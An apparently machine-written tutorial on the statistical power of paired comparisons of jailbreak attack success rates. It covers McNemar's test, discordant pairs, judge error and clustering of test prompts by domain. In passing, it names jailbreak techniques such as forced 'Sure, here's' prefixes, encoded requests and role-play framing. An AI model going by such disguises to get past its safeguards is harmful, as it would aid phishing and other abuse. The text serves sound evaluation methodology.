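# Statistical power in paired comparisons of attack success rates when test items are clustered

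## What a paired comparison of attack success rates measures

Developers of AI language models and outside evaluators test models by trying to make them misbehave, a practice known as red teaming. They send a model requests it ought to refuse, such as a request for help building a phishing website, and count how often it complies. The requests are often disguised to get past the model's safety training. Evaluators usually report the results as percentages, which they compare to claim that model B is safer than model A, or that this year's version is safer than last year's. Whether the percentages support such a claim is partly a statistical question. An evaluation with too few test prompts will often miss a real difference, and prompts that resemble one another provide less information than their number suggests.

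### Attempts, verdicts and rates

An attack attempt starts with a goal, which the evaluator writes as a prompt. The evaluator may send the prompt unchanged or transform it first, for instance by adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's" or rewriting the request in a code that the model can read. The model responds, and a judge decides whether the response contains the prohibited behaviour. The judge may be a person, a simple program that searches for particular phrases, or another language model with scoring instructions. The verdict is yes or no, recorded as 1 or 0.

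The attack success rate is the share of attempts, under a stated procedure, that the judge scores as successes. An item is one test prompt or goal that both models receive. When each model gets one attempt per item, this rate equals the share of items on which the attack succeeds. If there are several attempts per item, the evaluator needs a rule for combining them, and the choice can change the result a great deal.

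The example from here on has two models, A and B, and 400 items. The true attack success rate is 20% for A and 14% for B. The following table shows how often attacks succeed against both models on the same item, which these two rates don't determine.

| | Attack on B succeeds | Attack on B fails | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on A succeeds | 10% (40 items) | 10% (40 items) | 20% (80 items) |
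| Attack on A fails | 4% (16 items) | 76% (304 items) | 80% (320 items) |
| All items | 14% (56 items) | 86% (344 items) | 100% (400 items) |

For each item, the paired difference is A's result minus B's. It is 1 on the 40 items where only the attack on A succeeds, −1 on the 16 where only the attack on B does, and 0 on the other 344. The average is 24/400, or 6 percentage points, which equals the gap between the two rates. The 56 items on which the models differ are called discordant pairs. They make up 14% of the items, which is the discordance rate, and their split alone determines the direction of the result.

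### Why both models get the same items

An evaluator could test A on one set of 400 prompts and B on another, but one set may be easier to attack with. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to two students who sit different years' exams, where the one with the higher mark may have had the easier exam. If both sit the same exam, the same gap in marks is better evidence that one student is stronger.

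The gain is easy to calculate. A yes-or-no result with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for A and 0.1204 for B. With separate prompts the variance of the difference is the sum of the two, 0.2804 per item. With shared prompts, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out, the evaluator subtracts twice the covariance, a measure of how far the two models succeed and fail together:

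Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

In the example the covariance is 0.10 − 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.072, so the variance falls to 0.1364, less than half its value with separate prompts. Over 400 unrelated items, the standard error of the difference (the typical distance between the estimated and true differences) is 1.8 percentage points with shared prompts and 2.6 with separate ones. With separate prompts, an evaluator would need about 820 per model to get the standard error down to 1.8 points.

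The gain from pairing depends on roughly the same items being hard for both models. Miller expects some agreement even between unrelated models, and calls the resulting gain "free". Wang measured the paired variance over more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks it is close to p(1 − p) for a single model. The paired variance in the example, 0.1364, lies between the single-model values for B and A, so the table is at least plausible. However, Wang's examples come mostly from coding and mathematics, and attack prompts may behave differently.

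### False positives, power and the minimum detectable effect

The 400 items matter mainly as a sample. Following Miller, we can imagine that the evaluator drew them from a very large stock of similar prompts. The true rates of 20% and 14% are the rates over that stock. The evaluator sees only the rates for the 400 items drawn, which will be different, perhaps 18% and 15%.

The null hypothesis is that the two true rates are equal, which means that the "only A" and "only B" cells in the table have the same true share, say 7% each. Under the null hypothesis, 56 discordant pairs would split 28 to 28 on average, but chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 36 to 20, in either direction, between 4% and 5% of the time. An evaluator who then announces a difference has reported a false positive. By convention, evaluators set their tests so that this happens at most 5% of the time when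 the true rates are equal.

Power is the probability that the test finds a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. For the true 6-point gap between A and B, and 400 items unrelated to each other, power is about 90%, so roughly one such evaluation in ten would miss the gap. With separate prompts for the two models, power would drop to about 62%.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a design would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. At a 5% false-positive rate, Miller's formula puts it at about 2.8 standard errors, which in the example is 5.2 points with shared prompts and 7.4 with separate ones. The name is slightly misleading because the design can still detect smaller differences, though less often. With the same discordance rate, a true gap of 3 points would reach significance a little over a third of the time.

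These figures are often larger than people expect. In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 969 independent questions. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a safety evaluation of AI agents that operate a computer for a user, has 117 cases and uses an unpaired test. It reports a minimum detectable effect of 11.7 points in the rate at which agents leak information, or 14.8 points at 95% power.

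Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, shows the effect of low power more directly. Lin compared methods for choosing which frames of a long video to show a model before asking it a question. The comparison used 900 questions, and Lin then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the results. In 35.8% of the subsets, the ranking of the better and worse methods reversed. Some reversals were inevitable because the effects on the full set were only a point or two. But the research Lin examined regularly reports gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions, while the minimum detectable effect at 200 questions was between 8.3 and 10.4 points.

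Statistics cannot determine how small a difference an evaluation should detect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting from the smallest effect that would change the decision. For A and B, the question is whether a 6-point gap would lead anyone to choose a different model or add a safeguard.

### When two rates are comparable at all

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the attack success rates compared in published red teaming often do not measure the same thing. They distinguish the rate that an evaluator observes from the quantity it estimates, which is the probability that an attack succeeds given a population of goals, a set of attack conditions and a definition of success. A comparison is valid only if it makes sense to compare the two probabilities and the observed rates measure them accurately. Their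 analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which would be invalid however many patients took part.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends both on the model and on how the evaluator attacks, scores and samples. Changing any of these methods can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

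Models A and B have to be tested on the same goals. Giving both models the same items ensures this, but it doesn't guarantee that the items are good. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed prompts from an earlier study of jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse). Of ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A model that answers harmless questions more readily would look less safe on such a list. The comparison is also unfair if one developer has trained its model on the items. Using the same items for both models also doesn't make the domains comparable. A higher rate for fraud than for chemical weapons may only mean that the fraud prompts were easier to attack with.

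The comparison must also use the same rule for counting attempts and successes for both attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison on one model in which Generation Exploitation scored 89% and Greedy Coordinate Gradient scored 31%. For Generation Exploitation, the original researchers sampled 392 responses to each prompt, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted the prompt as a success if the judge agreed. For Greedy Coordinate Gradient, they sampled one response per prompt. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so much of the gap could come from the difference in counting.

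The same thing can happen between models. Suppose that attacks on one model always succeed on a fifth of the items and never on the rest, while attacks on another succeed 20% of the time on every item. With one attempt per item, both models have an attack success rate of 20%. If ten independent attempts are allowed per item and one success is enough, the first model's rate stays at 20% and the second's rises to 89%. Both rules are valid, but "more vulnerable" means something different under each, so readers can't interpret a report's percentages unless it states which rule it used.

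Finally, the judge must have the same error rates on both models. The expected attack success rate is the true success rate times the share of successes the judge catches, plus the true failure rate times the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. If either of these shares differs between A and B, two equally safe models will generally appear to differ. In an illustration by Chouldechova and colleagues, both models have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the expected scores are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on the first model and wrongly counts more failures as successes on the second. They also cite a real case in which the developers of an attack found that their judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harmful output, but rarely made that mistake on other models.

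Adding items does not fix any of these problems, because the expected rate does not depend on the number of items. More items shrink the standard error around the expected difference, so if that difference is wrong, the evaluator becomes more certain of a wrong answer. Take the two equally safe models that score 46% and 60%. If the verdicts on the two are unrelated, a test with 50 items per model would declare a difference about 29% of the time, and a test with 400 would do so about 98% of the time. Power calculations describe how well a design detects a difference in judged success, so they come after checking the conditions above, which determine whether that difference is a difference in safety.

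### An example from current practice

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) give a recent example of a careful paired analysis in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. They study defences that sit around a model, and compare conditions on the same prompts, such as an attack with and without an unrelated image attached. The running example compares two models instead, but the table has the same form. Zhang, Guan and colleagues use 100 prompts for each combination of model, attack and defence. They encode each prompt once and reuse the encoded text in every condition, so the encoding cannot cause a difference between the two results in a pair.

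For each such contrast, they run an exact two-sided McNemar test, which calculates how often fair coin tosses would split the discordant pairs at least as unevenly. They report 95% Wilson intervals for the individual rates, because the usual intervals are inaccurate near 0% and 100%, and they correct for the number of tests within each group of related questions. A hundred prompts are enough to detect large effects. But at the running example's 14% discordance rate, the minimum detectable effect with 100 prompts would be about 10 points, so a study of that size would miss the gap between A and B more often than not.

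The coin-toss calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, so an attack succeeding against only one side of the comparison on one prompt must not make the same outcome more or less likely on another. Pairing accounts for correlation between the two results on the same prompt, but not for correlation between different prompts. In the running example, the 400 items come from 20 domains of 20 items each, and a model with a weakness in fraud may well show it on many of the fraud prompts. The 90% power and the 5.2-point minimum detectable effect assume 400 independent items.

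## How sample size sets the power of McNemar's test

Suppose for now that the 400 items are independent. The power of the comparison then depends on how many discordant pairs the items produce and how unevenly those pairs split between the two models. The standard test for this situation, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only these two quantities.

### The test statistic

Let b be the number of items on which the attack succeeds only against A, and c the number on which it succeeds only against B. If the two true rates are equal, each discordant pair is as likely to fall on one side as on the other, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The difference b − c then averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(b + c). Dividing one by the other gives McNemar's statistic:

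z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

With a reasonable number of discordant pairs, z roughly follows a standard normal distribution when the rates are equal, so a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Some software instead compares z² with a chi-squared distribution, which is equivalent. If the 400 items reproduced the true shares exactly, b would be 40, c would be 16, and z would be 24/√56, or about 3.2.

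The 344 items on which the models agree do not enter the formula, but they affect the estimated gap, which is 24 out of all 400 items.

The same 6-point gap can therefore be easy or hard to detect. Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*, a paper on clinical trials, that power depends on the gap only through the share of discordant pairs that favour one side. That share is ½ + δ/(2ψ), where ψ is the discordance rate and δ is the gap between the two rates. For A and B it is 71%. If the models disagreed on 30% of items instead of 14%, the same gap would produce a 60:40 split, which is much closer to even. Detecting a 60:40 split with 80% power takes about 194 discordant pairs, compared with about 40 for a 71:29 split.

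*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether language models treat groups fairly, raised the number of prompt pairs in its planned test of uneven refusals from 30 to 50, because 30 pairs could have detected only flagrant one-sidedness. But a 75:25 split becomes detectable only at about 30 discordant pairs, so 60% of the 50 pairs would have to be discordant to detect it.

### From the discordance rate to a number of items

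The paired difference D is 1, 0 or −1, so D² is 1 on every discordant pair and 0 on every other item. The average of D² is therefore ψ, and the average of D is δ. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so:

Var(D) = ψ − δ²

For A and B this is 0.14 − 0.0036 = 0.1364, which matches the covariance formula. The two success rates affect it only through their difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which compares models before and after compression, concludes that the spread depends on how often two models disagree on individual items, not on how hard the benchmark is.

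The required number of items follows in two steps. When the true rates are equal, δ is zero and the variance is just ψ, so the test declares a difference if the observed gap exceeds z(α/2)·√(ψ/n). Here z(α/2) is 1.96 for a 5% false-positive rate. When the true gap is δ, the observed gap varies around δ with a standard deviation of √((ψ − δ²)/n). To clear the threshold with 80% probability, δ has to lie 0.84 of these standard deviations above it, and 0.84 is the value of z(β) for 80% power. Solving for n gives:

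n = [z(α/2)·√ψ + z(β)·√(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

For A and B, that is (1.96 × 0.374 + 0.84 × 0.369)² / 0.0036, or about 303 items. Power is about 90% with 400 items, 62% with 200, 36% with 100 and 20% with 50. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, smaller gaps require many more items. Detecting a 3-point gap with 80% power would take about 1,220 items at the same discordance rate.

Lachin (1992), in *Power and sample size evaluation for the McNemar test*, compared several sample-size formulas with the exact power. One common approximation tends to give too few items and another far too many. The formula above, usually credited to Connor, was fairly accurate and slightly conservative. Miller's formula uses ψ − δ² in both places, which lowers the number of items needed to compare A and B to about 297, a difference too small to matter when planning an evaluation.

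Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked this simpler version on real data from three pairs of models whose scores on a public leaderboard differed by 6 to 10 points. For each pair, Kotawala calculated how many questions were needed for 80% power and drew 1,000 random samples of that size. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples.

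The minimum detectable effect also depends on the discordance rate, so it can vary between comparisons on the same benchmark. In Lin's study of video questions, two methods of choosing frames disagreed on 35 of 200 questions (17.5%), and the minimum detectable effect was 8.3 points. When Lin compared conditions that differed in the evidence added to the prompt, the answers differed on only 2.5% to 7.5% of the questions, for which the same formula gives 3 to 5 points. Lin concludes that a 3-point effect in the second kind of comparison is more informative than a 3.5-point effect in the first. However, the calculation is unreliable at the low end, because 2.5% of 200 questions is only five discordant pairs, too few for the normal approximation.

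### What pairing gains

A comparison with separate sets of 400 prompts has 62% power, no better than one with 200 shared prompts. Reaching 80% with separate sets would take more than 600 prompts per model.

The benefit of pairing depends on the correlation between the two models' item scores, which is 0.52 for A and B. In the following table, the rates stay at 20% and 14% and only the correlation changes.

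| Correlation between item scores | Discordance rate | Items for 80% power | Power with 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.4% | 617 | 62% |
| 0.3 | 20.1% | 436 | 77% |
| 0.52 (A and B) | 14.0% | 303 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 9.0% | 194 | 98% |

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a post that accompanied Miller's paper, reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular evaluations. Comparing A and B takes more than twice as many items at a correlation of 0.3 as at 0.7, so an evaluator who assumes 0.7 and finds 0.3 will have planned a badly underpowered study. The correlation may be lower for attacks, since two developers can train their models to refuse different things.

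Pairing removes only the variation that the models share. Miller separates an item's average score, over many hypothetical attempts, from the randomness of a single response. The same items may be difficult for both models, but the randomness in their responses is independent. If responses vary a lot from attempt to attempt, the correlation between single results will be low even when the models have similar weaknesses. Repeated attempts on each item can reduce this noise.

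Kotawala measured the gain from pairing in 40 comparisons between open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The unpaired formula required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one in the median comparison, with a range of 1.3 to 5.4. These ratios closely match 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation. For A and B, this approximation gives 2.08, close to the ratio in the table.

The shortcut leads to a common mistake with power calculators. An evaluator who has only an unpaired calculator may multiply the number of items it gives per model by 1 − ρ. Kotawala shows that with some calculators the result is about half the correct number when the gap is small, because the shortcut adjusts the variance of a single model's results, while the variance of the paired difference includes a contribution from each model. In Kotawala's example, with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3,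 the shortcut gives 515 questions and the correct answer is 1,028. The mistake is easy to make with the widely used program G\*Power and with the pwr package for R. For A and B, the shortcut would suggest 147 items, which give about 50% power. G\*Power also has a separate procedure for McNemar's test that avoids the problem. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* describes this procedure, which offers approximate and exact calculations.

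### Power analysis in language processing

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) brought this kind of analysis to research on language processing, which had largely ignored power. It plots the power of McNemar's test against the size of the test set, the difference in accuracy, and the rate at which the two models agree, which is 1 − ψ. Power rises with all three. A and B correspond to 86% agreement and a 6-point difference.

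Card and colleagues estimated power by simulation instead of a formula. For A and B, a program would draw 400 items, each with a 10% chance of being a success only against A, a 4% chance of being one only against B, and an 86% chance of being concordant. It would run the chosen test, record whether the result was significant and in the right direction, and repeat this several thousand times. The share of runs that met both conditions is the estimated power. This takes minutes on a laptop and works for any test and any way of generating data that the evaluator can specify.

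Card and colleagues then applied the analysis to GLUE, a collection of language tasks that researchers used at the time to claim progress. On three of its test sets, the average reported improvement was well below the minimum detectable effect. On MRPC, a set of 1,725 sentence pairs, the average reported gain was 0.63 points and the minimum detectable effect was 1.62 points. Most of the papers had not tested for significance on the test set. They estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power.

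Research on attacks seems to be similar. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) reviewed papers from the previous three years that evaluated jailbreaks by attack success rate, and found that only about 5% of them statistically tested variation in that rate. Researchers who do run tests may not use the pairing. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models, with 250 results each, using the Mann-Whitney U test, which treats the two sets of results as independent samples. It found significant differences in 14 of the 21 pairs of models. If the models faced the same prompts, a paired test would probably have had more power.

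Low power also distorts the differences that evaluators find. With 100 items and the usual 14 discordant pairs, the observed gap between A and B must be at least about 7.3 points to be significant. The true gap is 6 points, so nearly every significant result would exaggerate it. Card and colleagues warn that results from underpowered experiments may even point in the wrong direction.

The evaluator has to guess the discordance rate before running the evaluation. Card and colleagues suggest estimating it from a validation set (separate items used to try out models before the final test). On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the agreement between pairs of models on the validation set correlated at 0.99 with their agreement on the test set. The evaluator can also predict the rate from earlier comparisons. For the accuracy tasks in GLUE, the baseline accuracy and the size of the improvement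 together explained 97% of the variation in agreement. Card and colleagues report no comparable figures for attacks, so an evaluator of attacks would probably need a pilot run.

The pilot can be part of the evaluation. Schepers and colleagues propose stopping partway, counting the discordant pairs without looking at which side they favour, and using the count to set the final sample size. This doesn't raise the false-positive rate, because when the two rates are equal, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either side, however many there are. In simulations with a target of 80% power and a first look after 30 pairs, power stayed at about 84% whether the true discordance rate was 17.5%, 20% or 30%. Looking too early makes the first estimate very noisy, which increases the average sample size. Trials with a first look after 15 pairs needed 96 pairs on average, compared with 79 when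 the first look came after 60.

### Four versions of the test

The statistic z relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when there are few discordant pairs. Statisticians have proposed several alternatives, which can give different results on the same data. If a sample of 400 items produces 57 discordant pairs, split 36 to 21, the asymptotic test (the formula above) gives a p-value of 0.047. The continuity-corrected test subtracts 1 from the absolute difference before dividing and gives 0.064. The exact test uses the coin-toss probabilities and gives 0.063. The mid-p test subtracts the probability of exactly 36 heads, 0.015, from the exact p-value and gives 0.048. At the 0.05 level, the difference between A and B is significant under the asymptotic and mid-p tests but not under the other two.

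Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared versions of the test in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. They used 9,595 scenarios with no true difference, covering 10 to 100 pairs and success rates from 0% to 100%. For each scenario, they calculated each version's false-positive rate by working through every possible outcome. They also calculated how many pairs each version needs to detect true differences of several sizes. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, with the number of pairs averaged over 15 settings. The last column follows from the definitions of the tests.

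| Version | Average false-positive rate (target 5%) | Pairs for 80% power at a 25-point gap | Fewest discordant pairs, all on one side, for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 4.3% | 42 | 4 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 43 | 5 |
| Exact | 2.0% | 49 | 6 |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 50 | 6 |

The exact test's false positive rate never exceeds 5%, but it is usually so far below 5% that the test loses power. The continuity-corrected test approximates the exact test and has the same problem. The asymptotic test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never rose above 5.4%. The mid-p test is not mathematically guaranteed to stay below 5%, but it did in every scenario. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test, or the asymptotic test if small violations are acceptable, and advise against ever using the exact or continuity-corrected test. They also rate highly an exact test that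 uses the concordant pairs, but it performs about as well as the mid-p test and is much harder to compute.

Both of the versions they reject are still in use. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the continuity correction, and *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish model with Llama 3.1 8B, uses the exact test. The choice of version affects power less in larger samples. With 500 items, Kotawala found a median power of 76% for the exact and continuity-corrected tests and 79% for the others. For A and B, the exact test needs roughly 335 items instead of 303 to reach 80% power, and with 400 items its power is about 87%.

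The choice of test version still matters for results near the threshold, whatever the sample size. In Kotawala's example, two models differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, and the asymptotic p-value is 0.049 while the exact one is 0.054. An evaluator who picks the version after seeing both p-values can call the difference significant or not, so it makes sense to name the test in advance. The mid-p test is a good default, and the exact test suits cases where a guaranteed limit on false positives is worth some lost power.

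### When attacks rarely succeed

The last column of the table matters when success rates are low. Five discordant pairs that all favour the same model have a two-sided exact p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. Six have a p-value of 0.031. An exact test therefore cannot reach significance at the 5% level with fewer than six discordant pairs, however many items the evaluator has run. If one pair favours the other model, significance requires at least nine discordant pairs, split 8 to 1.

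This limit can affect small evaluations even when success rates are not especially low. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tests eight attack methods on the same 50 requests for each of three models, and reasonably does not claim that the differences are statistically significant. With 50 items and a 14% discordance rate, the expected number of discordant pairs is seven. Even if every discordant pair favoured the same model, the exact test would detect the true gap of 14 points only about 72% of the time.

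Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new version of a model has halved the attack success rate from 1% to 0.5%. The number of items needed depends heavily on whether the attacks that still work are among those that worked before. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the usual limits of the discordance rate for two medical tests, and the same limits apply here. The lower limit is 0.5%, the difference between the two success rates, and it applies when every attack that succeeds against the new version also succeeds against the old one. The upper limit is 1.49%, and it applies when successes on the two versions are unrelated, in which case they almost never coincide at rates this low.

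The formula gives about 1,570 items with full overlap and about 4,680 with almost no overlap. The true number probably lies in between, since a new version of a model is likely to share some weaknesses with the old one. A cautious planner would use the upper figure. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study of cancer patients in Nairobi, uses the same formula in a similar way, setting the discordance rate to the sum of the two tools' miss rates, which in effect assumes that they never miss the same patient.

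With 1,570 items and full overlap, the evaluator would expect only about eight discordant pairs, all on the same side. The exact test would still have about 79% power, because six such pairs are enough for a significant result. With 520 items, the expected number falls to 2.6, and power is about 26% for the asymptotic test, 12% for mid-p and 5% for the exact test. All three are too low to be useful. The asymptotic test has the highest power because it requires only four discordant pairs on the same side for significance, but if there were no true difference, four discordant pairs would all fall on the same side one time in eight.

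The figure of 520 is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Kaur used 8,000 simulated evaluations per setting to calculate the power of AdvBench and seven other evaluation suites to detect the same halving, from 1% to 0.5%.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
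| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

XSTest has the lowest power of the eight benchmarks and SafetyBench the highest. According to Kaur, 80% power requires 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, and 4,670 with a two-sided test. The percentages in the table are consistent with a one-sided test. With a two-sided test, AdvBench would have about 15% power.

These calculations are unpaired, so they assume each model had its own set of prompts. The two-sided requirement of 4,670 is almost the same as the paired figure for successes that hardly overlap, because pairing doesn't help then. If the overlap were complete, a paired test would need about a third as many prompts, but AdvBench and HarmBench would still be much too small. SafetyBench would be large enough, but it is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety and doesn't measure attack success.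 XSTest doesn't either, since its 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses too much.

The harm rates are also assumptions. Kaur chose them from published estimates and applied the same rates to every suite, so the suites differ in the calculation only in their number of prompts. Kaur acknowledges this and warns against using the results to rank the suites by quality. At an assumed rate of 8%, half of the suites have adequate power to detect a halving of that rate. If the attacks were as effective as those on A and B, a paired test on 520 independent prompts would detect the 6-point gap about 96% of the time. The audit shows that suites of this size can't reliably compare two models that both almost always refuse, which is a narrower problem than the low percentages suggest.

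A suite that is too small to compare two models can still provide evidence about one model's harm rate. If the true rate were 1%, a model would have just under a 5% chance of giving no harmful responses to 299 independent prompts, so finding none on AdvBench is fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Both this calculation and the power calculation for McNemar's test treat every prompt as an independent draw. Kaur notes that many benchmark prompts come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, and the design effect then makes the real power even lower.

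## Why results within a domain are not independent

Attacks on similar subjects tend to succeed or fail together, so an evaluator who has seen the results on 19 fraud prompts can often guess the result on the twentieth. The more predictable that result is, the less new information the twentieth prompt provides.

### Where the dependence comes from

Few evaluators write 400 requests from scratch. It is quicker to write a few dozen and reword them, or to put different topics into one template. If one wording gets past a model's refusals, its near-copies probably will too.

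Repeated attempts on a single prompt are the extreme case of dependence. Kaur gives an example from the model card (the developer's published description) of Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and on four prompts the model gave a response that was more harmful than a fixed refusal. On one of those four, about half of the sampled responses were harmful. If all 1,640 responses were independent and harm was this rare, two harmful responses to the same prompt would be very unlikely.

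Developers also train models to refuse whole categories of request, and may train harder on some than on others. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that, with no attack applied, models responded unsafely 1.56% of the time for violent crimes and 3.65% for indiscriminate weapons, but 17.71% for hate and 20.31% for sexual content. Training is only one possible reason for these gaps. The criterion for success also varies with the type of harm. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that help with a harmful activity may have to be correct and usable to count as a success, whereas harassing text may count on its own.

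An attack method can also make results within a domain alike. A role-play story that gets a model to draft one phishing email will probably work for other phishing emails, since the requests differ only in detail. But a strong attack can also make domains more alike. In the MLCommons results, unsafe-response rates under attack ranged from 14.78% to 22.66% across hazards, a much narrower spread than without attacks.

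The judge may make the same error on many items in a domain. If it counts any mention of a toxic chemical as a successful attack, for example, it will misclassify harmless answers throughout the chemical weapons domain. The MLCommons benchmark omits results for one attack category, content framing and deception, because of a limitation in the evaluator.

### Intracluster correlation and the design effect

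A cluster is a group of items whose results may be correlated, such as a domain. The intracluster correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

ρ = (variance between clusters) / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the results on two items picked at random from the same domain. If ρ is 0, knowing an item's domain doesn't help to predict its result. If ρ is 1, every item in a domain has the same result.

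To see how this affects an average, take a cluster of m items, each with variance σ². If the items are independent, their sum has variance mσ². If they are correlated, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different items adds a covariance of ρσ², so the variance of the sum is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the cluster's average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. The design effect stays the same when averaging over several independent clusters of the same size. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would estimate the average equally well.

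Suppose ρ is 0.1 for the paired differences between A and B. With 20 items per domain, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the effective sample size is 400/2.9, or about 138. The standard error of the 6-point gap rises from 1.8 to 3.1 points, which cuts power from 90% to roughly 50%. Kaur cautions that the effective sample size is an approximation based on variances. An evaluator shouldn't use 138 in an exact binomial calculation as though it were a count of real trials.

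Even a correlation of 0.1 implies large differences between domains. The variance of the paired differences is 0.1364, so a tenth of it, 0.01364, lies between domains. The gap between A and B therefore has a mean of 6 points and a standard deviation across domains of about 11.7 points. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, attacks succeed more often against B than against A in about 30% of domains, even though B is the safer model overall.

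The evaluator can estimate ρ with a one-way analysis of variance, which compares the spread between group averages with the spread within groups. For k domains of m items each, the steps are:

1. Calculate the average paired difference in each domain and over all items.
2. Add up the squared distances of the domain averages from the overall average, multiply by m, and divide by k − 1. This is the mean square between domains, MSB.
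3. Add up the squared distances of all items from their own domain's average, and divide by the number of items minus k. This is the mean square within domains, MSW.
4. Estimate ρ as (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (m − 1) × MSW).

If ρ is 0.1 in the running example, MSW will be about 0.123 and MSB about 0.396. The estimate of ρ is then (0.396 − 0.123) / (0.396 + 19 × 0.123), which is 0.1. If the items were independent, MSB and MSW would be about equal and the estimate would be near zero. The estimate can be negative by chance, and evaluators then usually set it to zero.

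Twenty domains give only a rough estimate of the intraclass correlation. For an estimate of 0.1, the standard 95% confidence interval, which assumes approximately normal data, runs from about 0.04 to 0.23. The effective sample size could therefore be anywhere from about 75 to 230.

One way to estimate the correlation within domains is to subtract each domain's average from its items and measure the share of the variance that disappears. This works for domains with a thousand items, but it overstates the correlation in small ones because a domain's average partly reflects chance. With 20 items per domain, about 5% of the variance would disappear even if the items were independent.

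Unequal domain sizes increase the design effect further, because enlarging one domain adds more pairs of correlated items than shrinking another removes. The usual adjustment replaces m in the design effect with the sum of the squared domain sizes divided by the number of items. If ten domains had 30 items each and the other ten had 10, this value would be 25 instead of 20, and the design effect would rise from 2.9 to 3.4.

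### Why the correlation of the differences is what matters

The correlation in these formulas must be among the values the evaluator averages. These are the model's scores when the evaluator estimates one model's attack success rate, and the paired differences when the evaluator compares A and B. The two correlations can be very different.

If the fraud prompts are easy to attack with, both models will have high success rates on them. Pairing removes this shared difficulty, but not the variation in the gap between the models from one domain to another. The variance of the gap across domains follows the same formula as Var(A − B), with each domain's success rates in place of single results.

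The table below shows two ways the running example's results could spread over its 20 domains. Both patterns keep the overall rates at 20% and 14% and are compatible with the original shares of items that succeed against both models, only A, or only B.

| Pattern | Number of domains | Rate for A | Rate for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared difficulty | 4 | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
| Shared difficulty | 16 | 6% | 0% | 6 points |
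| Separate weaknesses | 10 | 26% | 8% | 18 points |
| Separate weaknesses | 10 | 14% | 20% | −6 points |

With shared difficulty, attacks succeed on most items in four domains and on very few in the rest, but the gap between A and B is 6 points in every domain. With separate weaknesses, neither model's rate varies much across domains, but the two rates move in opposite directions. The correlations follow from the rates in the table and the item variances, which are 0.16 for A, 0.1204 for B and 0.1364 for the difference.

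| Pattern | Correlation of A's scores | Correlation of B's scores | Correlation of differences | Design effect for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared difficulty | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate weaknesses | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 3.0 |

An evaluator who used the score correlations would misjudge the effective sample size in both cases. With shared difficulty, the correlations would give an effective sample of 30 to 39 items, although the comparison is as precise as one with 400 independent items. With separate weaknesses, B's scores would give about 255, but the true figure is about 133. The second error is more dangerous because it makes the evaluator overconfident.

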